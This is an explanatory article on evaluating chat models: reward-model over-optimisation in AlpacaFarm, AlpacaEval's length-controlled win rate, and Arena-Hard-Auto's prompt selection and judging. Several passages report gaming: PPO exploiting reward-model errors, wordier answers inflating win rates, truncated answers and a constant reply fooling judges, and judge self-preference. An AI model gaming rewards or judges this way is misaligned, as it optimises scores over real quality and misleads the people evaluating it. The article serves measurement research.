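A reward model only estimates what raters want, so picking the best of *n* answers by its score favors both good answers and answers it overrates. The answers improve at first, but as *n* grows or PPO runs for longer, optimization can exploit more of the reward model's errors, and the answers get worse while the score keeps rising.

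With human labels, win rates rose, peaked and then fell as optimisation increased. PPO did best after 40 to 80 steps of a run that could last 390. When a single GPT-4 prompt both supplied the training labels and judged the results, win rates did not fall, and best-of-1024 looked much better than PPO, whereas human raters favoured PPO. A researcher relying on that prompt would have picked the wrong method and pushed the optimisation too far.

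AlpacaFarm suggests that the raters' consistency might explain the difference, and measures how often a single verdict differed from the majority of three others from the same source.

| Source of training labels | Verdicts that differ from the majority | Win rate eventually falls |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 35% | Yes |
| 13 simulated raters with 25% flipped | 43% | Yes |
| 13 simulated raters without flips | 26% | No |
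| One GPT-4 prompt | 10% | No |

Randomly flipping some of the labels from the single GPT-4 prompt also seemed to produce a fall, so the random errors mattered more than the number of judges. A reward model trained on inconsistent labels makes more mistakes that optimisation can exploit.

The researchers, however, built the simulator to reproduce the over-optimisation they had already seen in the human data, so it did not predict the effect independently. They tried flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the labels and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that produced the effect. This is a reasonable way to build a simulator, but it leaves open whether the same rate would suit another base model or another group of raters. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) nevertheless used both AlpacaFarm's version of the data and the 25% rate in its own experiments on over-optimisation.

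The single GPT-4 prompt, a consistent rater, was better than the noisy simulator for training a model to use as it is, even though the noisy simulator was more realistic. PPO reached a human win rate of 50% with the single prompt's labels, 43% with the noisy simulated labels, and 55% with human labels.

Later work on reward models also found that accuracy on individual pairs is a poor guide to training results. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that a reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still be a very slow teacher. This happens when it gives nearly the same score to all the answers that the chat model is likely to write, because training then has almost nothing to push on. The minimum time for a given improvement grows in proportion to

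*V*^(−1/3)

where *V* is the average variance of those scores. If *V* falls to a thousandth of its value and nothing else changes, the minimum time rises tenfold. Since *V* depends on the chat model as well, the best reward model for one chat model may be a poor one for another.

*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found something similar in practice. Its scores helped identify the worst reward models, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about equally good results with PPO. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the chat model came from different starting models, even if the reward model had a top score.

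### Why agreement and ranking are different things

AlpacaFarm's coin tosses show how a judge can be bad at individual comparisons and good at ranking. Suppose a method's true win rate with some judge is *p*, and a program then flips 25% of that judge's verdicts at random. The measured win rate becomes

0.75*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*) = 0.25 + 0.5*p*

The flips would move every win rate halfway towards 50% without changing the order of the methods. PPO's 46.8% would become 48.4%, and SFT 10k's 36.7% would become 43.4%. Agreement with the human majority would fall from 65% to 57.5%, which would make the judge look nearly useless. But the comparison would lose only precision, because the gaps between methods would halve.

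Errors that favour one method are far more damaging. For example, two methods might each have a true win rate of 50%, with a judge that is right on 90% of comparisons. If all the judge's mistakes on the first method turn losses into wins, and its mistakes on the second are split evenly in both directions, the first method will score 60% and the second 50%.

AlpacaEval's documentation reports a comparison of judges based on AlpacaFarm's human ratings. For about 650 instructions, four crowdworkers had rated the same pair of answers. The developers calculated how often each judge agreed with the majority of three of the crowdworkers, and how well its ranking of nine models matched the human ranking.

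| Judge | Agreement with the human majority | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| One crowdworker | 65.7% | 1.00 |
| GPT-4 with LMSYS's prompt | 65.3% | 0.98 |
| GPT-4 with an AlpacaFarm prompt | 66.4% | 0.85 |
| Text-davinci-003 | 64.1% | 0.85 |
| Always choosing the longer answer | 62.2% | 0.27 |

A rule that ignores content and favors wordy responses has an agreement score within four points of a human rater's, but it ranks the models very badly. It favors the same wordy models across prompts, so its errors add up instead of cancelling out. According to the documentation, a correlation based on nine models is not very reliable. The difference between 0.85 and 0.98 may therefore mean little, but the rule's drop to 0.27 is much harder to attribute to chance.

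Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, studied the difference on a larger scale, with 48 judges and 63 chat models. They compared each judge's ranking with Chatbot Arena's and found that the judges most accurate on individual pairs were not always the best at ranking. They argue that accuracy depends only on how many errors a judge makes, while a ranking also depends on which models those errors affect. Some reward models with 8 billion parameters ranked the chat models about as well as language models that are much larger.

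Current judges can also rank models well despite low agreement with individual human votes. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges decide 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles among nine models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed only weakly with the individual votes (Cohen's kappa of 0.30), but its ranking closely matched the human one (Kendall's tau of 0.89). With 25 verdicts per pair of models, it reliably picked the model people preferred in 22 of 23 pairs. With human votes, eight pairs needed at least 50 each, because individual voters are so inconsistent. GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and a tau of 0.17, and in 16 of the 23 pairs it did not reliably pick the preferred model at any sample size tested. Agreement is still worth measuring, since the judges with higher agreement tended to rank better in this group, but it cannot replace a direct check of the ranking,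 which AlpacaFarm provided.

### One small model and thirteen crowdworkers

AlpacaFarm's check covers a narrow range of conditions. All the trained models started from LLaMA-7B, and every instruction was a fairly simple request with no follow-up. A method that helps a weak model write fuller answers may not help a stronger model that already writes them.

The researchers tested 34 crowdworkers on 25 comparisons and kept the 16 who agreed best with the researchers' own verdicts. They later dropped one who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time, the rate expected from random clicking. The final validation relied on only 13 people. Selecting raters this way removes careless ones, but it also favors those who agree with the researchers and, slightly, those who agree with GPT-4.

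A different panel of raters could have changed the result. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two groups of people who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so they were evidently valuing something else rather than rating at random. AlpacaFarm had no expert panel, so its correlation of 0.98 applies to what its crowdworkers liked, including long answers and lists.

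The methods' scores were also fairly far apart, which makes them easier for any judge to rank. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) found that every judge it tested correlated poorly with people when the compared models performed similarly, even if the judge's overall correlation was high. Two versions of DPO are likely to score closer together than PPO and binary FeedME did.

The simulation also did not give reliable settings for the methods. PPO includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, and the researchers set its strength to 0.002 with simulated labels and 0.02 with human ones. Using the simulated setting to train on human preferences would have made the penalty a tenth of the suitable strength.

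Finally, the simulation needs a rater much more capable than the model being trained. GPT-4 easily met that condition for LLaMA-7B, but Dubois and colleagues pointed out that a developer building a state-of-the-art model would have no such rater.

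## AlpacaEval: the leaderboard and its correction for answer length

In 2023, many of AlpacaFarm's developers released AlpacaEval, which kept the 805 instructions but dropped most of the simulator. It gives each chat model a win rate against a fixed baseline and lists the results on a public leaderboard that anyone can submit to. Longer answers could raise a model's win rate, so in 2024 the developers added a statistical correction for length.

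### From simulator to leaderboard

AlpacaEval made three changes to AlpacaFarm's test. It merged the instruction and input into one prompt for the examples that had a separate input, which were about a quarter of the total and all from the Self-Instruct set. It raised the limit on answers from 300 tokens to 2,000 and used new answers from text-davinci-003, the baseline. It also replaced the 13 noisy judges with GPT-4, which used a single prompt, received the two answers in random order and gave its most probable verdict. The 13 judges had imitated human inconsistency, which was useful for simulating training but only adds noise to a comparison of finished models.

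This judge agreed with the majority of human raters on 69.2% of comparisons, a little more often than a single crowdworker did. When one answer was clearly longer, the judge chose it 68% of the time, compared with 64% for crowdworkers. AlpacaEval's documentation recommends avoiding judges that choose the longer answer more than 70% of the time in such cases.

Developers add a model to the leaderboard by generating the 805 answers, paying for the judge's verdicts and sending both to the maintainers with an updated score. The maintainers rerun the test only for models in the top five, which they mark as "verified". Most scores are therefore the developers' own measurements, although anyone can download the answers and verdicts behind them.

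The documentation also reports that with 150 randomly drawn prompts, a significance test separated 74 of the 78 pairs among 13 models, but those models differed greatly in quality. Guanaco-65B and Vicuna-13B had win rates of 71.8% and 70.4%, each with a standard error of 1.6 points, so even all 805 prompts could not rank them reliably. Self-Instruct separated the models least well of the five source collections.

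### GPT-4 Turbo as baseline and judge

Text-davinci-003 soon became too easy to beat as a baseline. GPT-4 won 95.3% of its comparisons and Anthropic's Claude won 88.4%, which left little room for better models to show an improvement. AlpacaEval 2 became the default version on 3 January 2024, with GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-1106-preview) as both baseline and judge. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 4 January as the shutdown date for text-davinci-003. The stronger baseline lowered scores sharply, with Alpaca-7B falling from 26.5% to 2.6%.

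The new judge outputs a single token that names the better answer, and the program reads the probability the judge assigned to each name. If the judge gives the tested model's answer a probability of 0.7, the model gets 0.7 of a win, so a narrow preference counts for less than a clear one. A full run costs less than $10 and takes less than three minutes.

To the developers' surprise, the shorter reply and the use of probabilities also weakened the judge's bias toward long answers, though the bias remained large.

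### Longer answers from the same model

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured the length bias by adding a one-sentence instruction to the prompts, either to give as much detail as possible or to be concise while still including everything necessary. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against itself is 50% by definition. It fell to 22.9% with the instruction to be concise and rose to 64.3% with the instruction to give detail.

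Weaker models could gain places in the same way. Claude 2.1 normally scored 15.7%, behind the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (15.8%) and Mixtral 8x7B, an open model (18.3%). When told to be detailed, Claude 2.1 scored 24.4% and would have passed both.

The March 2024 leaderboard had some odd results that fit this pattern. That same version of GPT-4 averaged 1,140 characters per answer. The company Snorkel trained a Mistral model with DPO and submitted the best of 16 answers to each prompt. Those answers averaged 2,616 characters and had a win rate of 34.9%, more than twice GPT-4's.

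AlpacaEval's developers at first did not correct for length because their crowdworkers also preferred long answers, but a public leaderboard gives model developers a reason to make their models wordier. Length may help predict which answers people prefer among existing models, but stop doing so once developers add text to raise their scores.

### The length-controlled win rate

The correction is an estimate of what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. Nobody can observe that directly, so Dubois and colleagues estimated it from the verdicts they already had, using logistic regression. This method adds up several terms and converts the sum *t* into a probability between 0 and 1:

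logistic(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*))

Chatbot Arena's Bradley–Terry model uses the same curve. For a tested model *m*, a baseline *b* and an instruction *x*, the probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer is

P(*m* wins) = logistic( [θ(*m*) − θ(*b*)] + φ · tanh(*d*/*s*) + [ψ(*m*) − ψ(*b*)] · γ(*x*) )

The terms in the sum work as follows:

- The model term, θ(*m*) − θ(*b*), measures how much better or worse the tested model does than the baseline in general, apart from length. It is positive if the tested model is better.
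- The length term depends on *d*, the length of the tested model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and on *s*, the standard deviation of those differences across the prompts. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the verdicts follow length, and is positive if longer answers tend to win. The function tanh is nearly a straight line around zero but never goes above 1 or below −1, so each further paragraph matters less than the one before.
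- In the instruction term, γ(*x*) measures how hard the instruction is for the baseline. It is high where models in general do well against the baseline. The coefficient ψ(*m*) − ψ(*b*) measures how closely the tested model follows that general pattern.

To get the length-controlled win rate, one removes the length term and averages the remaining prediction over all the instructions:

LC win rate = 100 × mean over *x* of logistic( [θ(*m*) − θ(*b*)] + [ψ(*m*) − ψ(*b*)] · γ(*x*) )

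The developers wanted to keep two properties of an ordinary win rate. A model scores exactly 50% against itself, and if A scores 38% against B, then B scores 62% against A. The formula keeps the first property because the θ values cancel when a model is compared with itself, and so do the ψ values, which leaves logistic(0) = 0.5. It keeps the second because swapping the two models reverses the sign of both remaining terms, and logistic(−*t*) = 1 − logistic(*t*). Setting the length term to zero preserves both properties, since that term is already zero for identical answers and only changes sign in a swap. Dividing the win rate by answer length would generally break both.

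An invented case shows the size of the effect. Suppose the model and instruction terms add up to −0.5 on some prompt, the length coefficient is 0.6, and the tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the length term is 0.46, and the predicted raw probability of a win is

logistic(−0.5 + 0.46) = logistic(−0.04) ≈ 49%

Without the length term it is

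logistic(−0.5) ≈ 38%

The model looked about equal to the baseline because it wrote more. If its answer had been one standard deviation shorter, the raw probability would have been 28%, but the length-controlled probability would still have been 38%.

The fitting takes two steps. The first regression uses all the models together to estimate each instruction's difficulty. With those values fixed, a separate regression for each model estimates its three remaining coefficients from its 805 verdicts. Adding a new model therefore leaves every earlier score unchanged. The fitted coefficients also predict a win rate for any two models on the leaderboard, including pairs the judge never compared.

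### What the correction changed

AlpacaEval has ranked models by the controlled win rate since 12 March 2024 and still shows the raw one beside it. The table gives both for the experiment with concise and detailed answers:

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Normal: raw | Normal: controlled | Detailed: raw | Detailed: controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
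| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca-7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

The correction shrinks GPT-4 Turbo's range from 41 points to about 10 and nearly eliminates Mixtral's. It has less effect on the other models. Claude 2.1 still gains five points from giving detailed answers, which is enough to match GPT-4's normal score. GPT-3.5's range grows slightly, from 5.4 points to 6.2, though it shrinks relative to the model's score. Part of the remaining range may reflect real differences in quality, since a model told to be concise can leave out something useful.

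The correction raised proprietary models most on the leaderboard, because their answers were often much shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's. The June 2023 GPT-4 rose 20 places, Mistral Large ten and Claude 3 Opus five. Snorkel's model fell eight places and finished just behind that GPT-4, with 30.0% against 30.2%. Open models that had gone through preference training fell most. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the length bias. The models' developers may not have intended this, since preference training can lengthen answers by itself.

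*Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025) reports that most of its training methods raised a small model's raw win rate, but many lowered the model's length-controlled win rate.

The main evidence for the correction is that it brought AlpacaEval's rankings closer to Chatbot Arena's. Over 38 models, the Spearman correlation between the two rose from 0.94 to 0.98, which implies that the typical (root-mean-square) gap between a model's two ranks fell from about 3.8 places to 2.2. A bootstrap, which recalculates a result on many random resamples of the data, gave a p-value of 0.07 for the improvement. This is above the conventional threshold of 0.05, so the improvement is likely but not certain.

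The 38 models also ranged from very weak to very strong. LMSYS (2024) repeated the comparison on 20 top models and found a correlation of 0.91 for length-controlled AlpacaEval, the same as for MT-Bench. Separability, the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap, was 83% for AlpacaEval and 23% for MT-Bench. LMSYS published these figures to promote a rival test, Arena-Hard-Auto, but removing the weak models would be expected to lower the correlation from 0.98.

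The match with Chatbot Arena can be much worse among newer models. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) lists both win rates for twelve models that ranked between 10th and 58th in the Arena. Their Arena order correlates at only 0.34 with the length-controlled win rate and 0.50 with the raw one. Gemini 1.5 Flash, 41st in the Arena, has the highest length-controlled win rate of the twelve (57.0%), ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash (53.9%), which was 10th. Twelve models are too few to show that the correction made the match worse, but the 0.98 correlation does not hold for every group of models.

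### Truncated answers and other ways to cheat

A correction for length creates a new way to cheat. A developer could cut answers to a few characters wherever the model does badly and leave the good answers unchanged. The short answers would lose, but a simple regression would attribute those losses to length and predict a high win rate for answers as long as the baseline's.

Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's answers. The doctored answers had a raw win rate of 3.7%, but a simple version of the correction raised it to 25.9%. To limit this effect, the developers added regularisation, a penalty that keeps the length coefficient φ small unless the data strongly support a larger value. The regression then uses length to explain only what the model term can't. This cut the doctored answers' score to 12.2%, still 8.5 points above their raw win rate, and had almost no effect on honest submissions.

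"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" compares its length-controlled win rate with two simpler corrections. The length-balanced win rate is the average of a model's win rates on prompts where its answer is longer than the baseline's and on prompts where it is shorter. The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length. The paper measures each metric's sensitivity to length as the spread of a model's scores when it is prompted to answer concisely, normally and in detail, divided by the average of those scores.

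| Measure | Points gained by truncation | Sensitivity to requested length | Correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.0 | 26% | 0.94 |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |
| Length-normalised | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |

The length-balanced figure is easy to game because a few good long answers can make up half of the score. Normalisation is very simple and resists truncation best, but its result is no longer clearly interpretable as a win rate.

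Controlling for length does not protect the judge from other kinds of manipulation. Zheng, Pang and colleagues report in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that a constant reply unrelated to the prompts reached an 86.5% length-controlled win rate.

### When the extra length is useful

The correction uses a regression that is meant to remove the effect of answer length on the judge's verdict and keep the effect of answer quality. This assumes that the regression can tell the two effects apart, but they are hard to separate. An answer that explains four causes of the Great Depression is longer than one that explains two, and it may also be better. If such answers win, the regression attributes some of their success to length, and the correction removes that part from the model's score.

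*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) compared the correction with human judgments. GPT-4 Turbo answered the 805 instructions under each of three extra prompts, and 25 people from the technology industry compared its answers with the baseline's.

| Extra prompt | Human win rate | Raw win rate | Controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
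| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The raw win rate stays within about five points of the human win rate. The length-controlled win rate differs from the human one by up to 24 points and ranks the last two prompts in the wrong order. Readers preferred the detailed, relevant and logical answers two times out of three, but the length-controlled score makes them look no better than the baseline.

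Hu and colleagues conclude that adjusting for length afterwards is unreliable, but their table does not quite prove that. The raters compared answers of unequal length, which is also what the raw win rate measures, and they may have had a length bias of their own. The controlled win rate instead estimates which answers would be preferred if their lengths were equal. But users receive the answers the model actually gives, and the table shows that the controlled win rate can be a poor guide to whether people will like them.

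Two other tests by the same group suggest that the judge could detect crude padding and did not simply favour longer answers. Repeating GPT-4 Turbo's answer three times lowered its win rate below 50%, and so did filling answers with broad, unrelated detail. The judge may still have favoured extra text that added information, but a human reader would often value that too.

The correction is least reliable for very long answers. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo answer the instructions within five different ranges of length:

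| Average length in words | Raw win rate | Controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

The controlled win rate works reasonably well for the first four sets, since the same model wrote all the answers and its score moves by only about ten points. In the last set the score drops by 18 points. The baseline's answers averaged 364 words, so nearly all the answers in that set must have been far longer. The regression then has hardly any pairs of similar length to fit, and its estimate for equal lengths depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

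Their alternative, AdapAlpaca, stores five baseline answers to each instruction, one for each range of length, and compares the tested answer with the baseline in the same range. With this method, the judge's win rates for the three extra prompts came within about one point of the human win rates. The method needs no regression, but a range of 200 words still allows one answer to be much longer than the other. A baseline answer that has to reach 900 words on a simple question may also be worse than a shorter one would be.

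AdapAlpaca also gives a rough estimate of how much preference training improves answers other than by making them longer. Hu and colleagues tested three sizes of Tülu 2, an open chat model, before and after DPO. Against the usual baseline, DPO raised the raw win rate by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points. Against baseline answers of similar length, the gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points, so length explains some of the improvement but not most of it.

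You often can't tell from a single score whether a penalty for length was fair. Geng and colleagues trained one model on preferences from GPT-4o and another by their simpler rule of preferring the larger model's answer. The first model did worse on AlpacaEval 2, and they think the length correction was probably responsible, because that model's answers were about 200 characters longer. The length-controlled win rate doesn't show whether the extra text was padding or useful explanation.

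### Upkeep and use in 2025 and 2026

According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, the latest published version of the official leaderboard dates from 27 December 2024, so it has none of the leading models released in 2026. OpenAI shut down gpt-4-1106-preview, the official judge that produced the old scores, on 26 March 2026. The baseline's answers are still available as a file, but nobody can now use OpenAI's public service to score a new model with the same judge.

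Researchers still use the 805 instructions with other judges. *Olmo 3* switched to GPT-4.1, which its developers considered more reliable and which cut the cost by about 90%. Its length-controlled win rates can therefore be used to compare stages of its own training but should not be compared with figures from the old judge. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026), on making models safer without making them less useful, used GPT-4.1-mini with a new prompt and counted ties as half a win. It also replaced the regression with an instruction in the prompt to ignore length, though such an instruction had not been enough for earlier judges.

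Researchers have also applied the regression to other tasks. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it for answers tailored to individual users. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) uses it for translations, where the raw and controlled win rates differed by only one or two points. The small difference makes sense because a translation's length depends mostly on the original text. That paper also says a stable estimate needs at least about 400 items, so the method would not suit a set of 80 questions.

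*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of how much judges' verdicts vary, points out that length control can reorder a leaderboard but cannot change which answer the judge preferred on any prompt. Nor does it stop a judge from reversing its verdict when asked again. For some of its checks, the study used a simpler safeguard and counted only prompts on which the two answers differed in length by at most 25%. This requires no assumption about the shape of the length effect, but it discards prompts, and a model that always writes much more than the baseline would have almost none left.

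## Arena-Hard-Auto: five hundred prompts selected from user traffic

AlpacaEval's length correction changed how scores were calculated but kept the same 805 requests, most of them fairly simple. In April 2024 the group behind Chatbot Arena released Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 harder prompts that visitors had typed into the site. Language models did most of the selection, so the group could build a new set whenever the old one was no longer useful. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, BenchBuilder, and reports a 98.6% correlation with human rankings. That figure comes from the most favourable of several comparisons in the paper; another gives 93.2%.

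### From 200,000 prompts to 500

BenchBuilder started with 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and went through five steps:

1. A program removed duplicates, conversations with more than one turn, and prompts in languages other than English.
2. An embedding model turned each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar lists for prompts of similar meaning. A clustering program then grouped the prompts into about 4,000 topics.
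3. GPT-4 Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. The number of qualities it found is the prompt's quality score, from 0 to 7.
4. The program discarded every prompt that scored below 6 and every topic whose mean score was below 5. More than 500 topics remained.
5. It picked 250 of these topics at random and drew two prompts from each.

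Four examples show how the scores work:

| Prompt | Qualities found | Mean score of its topic |
|---|---|---|
| "Yo, what up my brother" | 0 | 2.7 |
| Who was the US president in 1975? | 4 | 3.2 |
| Find an accelerating airplane's final speed and the force on it | 6 | 5.0 |
| Write a program that counts the faces in each frame of a video | 7 | 5.5 |

Drawing two prompts per topic keeps the most popular topics from filling the set, but it also means the set doesn't reflect how often people ask about each one.

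Labelling all 200,000 prompts cost about $500. On 200 prompts, GPT-4 Turbo's labels agreed with the majority vote of three other language models 85.6% of the time. No person labelled these prompts, so this check would miss a mistake that all the models share. A more useful test compared pairs of models on 50 prompts at each quality score. The stronger model's lead grew with the score in all three pairs, which included Claude 3 Sonnet against the smaller Claude 3 Haiku.

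### Scoring the answers

GPT-4 Turbo judges each tested model's answers against those of a baseline, the March 2023 version of GPT-4. For each prompt, the judge first writes its own answer. It then looks for mistakes in the two models' answers and gives one of five verdicts: either answer is significantly better, either is slightly better, or they tie. It judges each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, so evaluating a model takes 1,000 verdicts and costs about $20.

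Arena-Hard-Auto's "win rate" weights verdicts by strength, so it is not the percentage of prompts on which the model wins. A strong preference counts as three wins, a slight one as one win and a tie as half a win (Yorke, 2026, *Behind Aggregate Scores*). A model that narrowly wins six verdicts and clearly loses four therefore gets 6 wins and 12 losses, for a score of 33%, although the judge preferred its answer 60% of the time.

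The researchers fit a Bradley–Terry model to these weighted wins and convert the result into a win rate against the baseline. Since the baseline takes part in every comparison, the fit should give about the same number as dividing the weighted wins by the total weight. The model becomes useful when they add terms for style. They then resample the verdicts 100 times, recalculating the scores each time, to get a 95% confidence interval, usually two or three points either way. These intervals may be too narrow, because resampling single verdicts treats the two verdicts on each prompt as independent.

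The judge can miss mistakes even after writing its own answer first. One prompt asks for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music in plain text. GPT-4 Turbo, the judge, wrote a tune, found no significant mistakes in either model's answer, and slightly preferred GPT-4's to GPT-3.5's for its more traditional structure. Both models' tunes are marked as having four beats to the bar, but GPT-4's bars have two beats and GPT-3.5's have three.

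### Measuring a benchmark

Spearman's correlation ignores how sure a test is of its ranking, so Li and colleagues added three measures.

**Separability** is the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet's interval runs from 44.5 to 49.5, Claude 3 Haiku's from 39.0 to 44.0, and that of GPT-4's June 2023 version from 35.1 to 40.3. Sonnet's interval overlaps neither of the others, but Haiku's and GPT-4's overlap, so two of the three pairs are separable, or 67%.

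**Agreement with confidence** measures how well a test agrees with Chatbot Arena on the order of models. Each pair of models that the Arena separates scores +1 if the test puts the pair in the same order, −1 if it puts them in the opposite order, and 0 if it can't separate them. The agreement is the average score, so a test that gets three of five pairs right, gets one wrong and can't separate the other scores (3 − 1) / 5 = 40%. The paper's definition also gives 0 to pairs that the Arena can't separate. But the Arena separates only 85.8% of pairs, so under that definition no test could reach Arena-Hard-Auto's 90.9%. The definition above comes from the original announcement, *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024).

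**The pair-rank Brier score** treats the test as a forecast. For each pair, the test's scores and their uncertainty give a probability *P* that model A is better than model B. The outcome *O* is 1 if the Arena ranks A higher and 0 otherwise. The score is

mean over all pairs of (*P* − *O*)²

and lower is better. If A really is better, a forecast of 0.9 costs 0.01 and a forecast of 0.6 costs 0.16. If A is worse, they cost 0.81 and 0.36, so a test that is going to be wrong does better to be unsure. A test that always gave 0.5 would score 0.25.

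The researchers compared three tests on 20 models, using all of Chatbot Arena's English votes as the yardstick:

| Measure | Arena-Hard-Auto | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Agreement with confidence | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| Spearman correlation | 93.2% | 91.9% | 89.9% |
| Brier score | 0.069 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Twenty models make 190 pairs, of which Arena-Hard-Auto separates 166, AlpacaEval 158 and MT-Bench 43. Arena-Hard-Auto therefore separates only eight more pairs than AlpacaEval, but 123 more than MT-Bench.

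MT-Bench separates only 43 pairs, so its agreement could hardly be higher than the 26.6% it scored. It must have put nearly all of those 43 in the Arena's order. Its rankings are usually uncertain but seldom wrong with high confidence, so it gets a better Brier score than AlpacaEval despite separating far fewer models.

### What the selection adds

Arena-Hard-Auto differs from MT-Bench in its judge, its scoring and its number of prompts, so this comparison can't show whether selecting prompts helped. To test selection separately, Li and colleagues ran BenchBuilder on 150,000 requests from the WildChat logs. They drew 250 prompts from the best topics and another 250 at random, and used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge for both sets.

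| Measure | 250 selected prompts | 250 random prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Separability | 86.7% | 75.6% |
| Agreement with confidence | 88.6% | 36.4% |
| Spearman correlation | 91.5% | 45.5% |

The random prompts still separated three quarters of the model pairs, but often ranked them in the wrong order. Two random sets of 500 Chatbot Arena prompts had a similar problem, with correlations of 64.7% and 72.5%, compared with 94.7% for Arena-Hard-Auto under the same conditions. This is surprising, because random Arena prompts should resemble the ones people vote on more closely than hard prompts do. A likely explanation is that two strong models both answer easy prompts correctly, leaving the judge to choose by length and layout, while hard prompts lead to mistakes that the judge can find.

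The benefit doesn't seem to depend on using GPT-4 Turbo to judge prompt quality. When Llama 3 70B labelled the prompts instead, for about $45, the resulting set had the same 96.4% correlation on ten models as Arena-Hard-Auto.

### Why the paper gives both 93.2% and 98.6%

The correlation depends on which human votes the researchers used for comparison and whether they applied style control, a statistical adjustment for length and formatting. All four figures below are for the same 20 models.

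| Votes from Chatbot Arena | Style control on the votes | Style control on Arena-Hard-Auto | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All English prompts | No | No | 93.2% |
| Hard English prompts | No | No | 96.7% |
| Hard English prompts | Yes | No | 94.9% |
| Hard English prompts | Yes | Yes | 98.6% |

With 20 models, 93.2% means that a model's two ranks typically differ by about two places, and 98.6% means they differ by about one. Chatbot Arena picks its "hard" prompts by a method similar to BenchBuilder, so the last three rows compare the judge with people on much the same kind of request, which is a sensible way to test the judge. But the 98.6% applies to hard English prompts after a correction for style, so 93.2% is a better measure of how well the test matches Chatbot Arena's overall English ranking.

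Later papers often cite results from the test without the conditions under which they were measured. *SPARD* (2026), on a reinforcement learning method, cites a figure of 98.6% for the second version of the test, then uses only the creative-writing prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The 98.6% was measured with different prompts, a different judge and a different baseline.

### Other judges and self-preference

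Li and colleagues also tried other judges on the 20 models:

| Judge | Separability | Spearman correlation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87.4% | 93.2% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.1% | 95.2% | 0.064 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 83.7% | 77.0% | 0.170 |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.6% | 70.5% | 0.196 |
| GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini combined | 89.5% | 96.5% | 0.065 |

Separability hardly changes when a different judge is used, but the correlation with human rankings falls as low as 70.5%. High separability is therefore not evidence that a ranking is correct.

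The announcement gives some reasons for Claude 3 Opus's poor result as a judge. The model rarely called an answer "significantly better", and it treated errors in code and mathematics as minor even when they ruined the answer. Such leniency pulls every score towards 50%, which could explain why Yi-34B, a weak open model, rose from 23.1 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge to 46.6 with Claude. But leniency can't explain why Claude 3 Opus's own score rose from 60.4 to 71.8, away from 50%. That looks like self-preference, although Opus still ranked a version of GPT-4 Turbo above itself.

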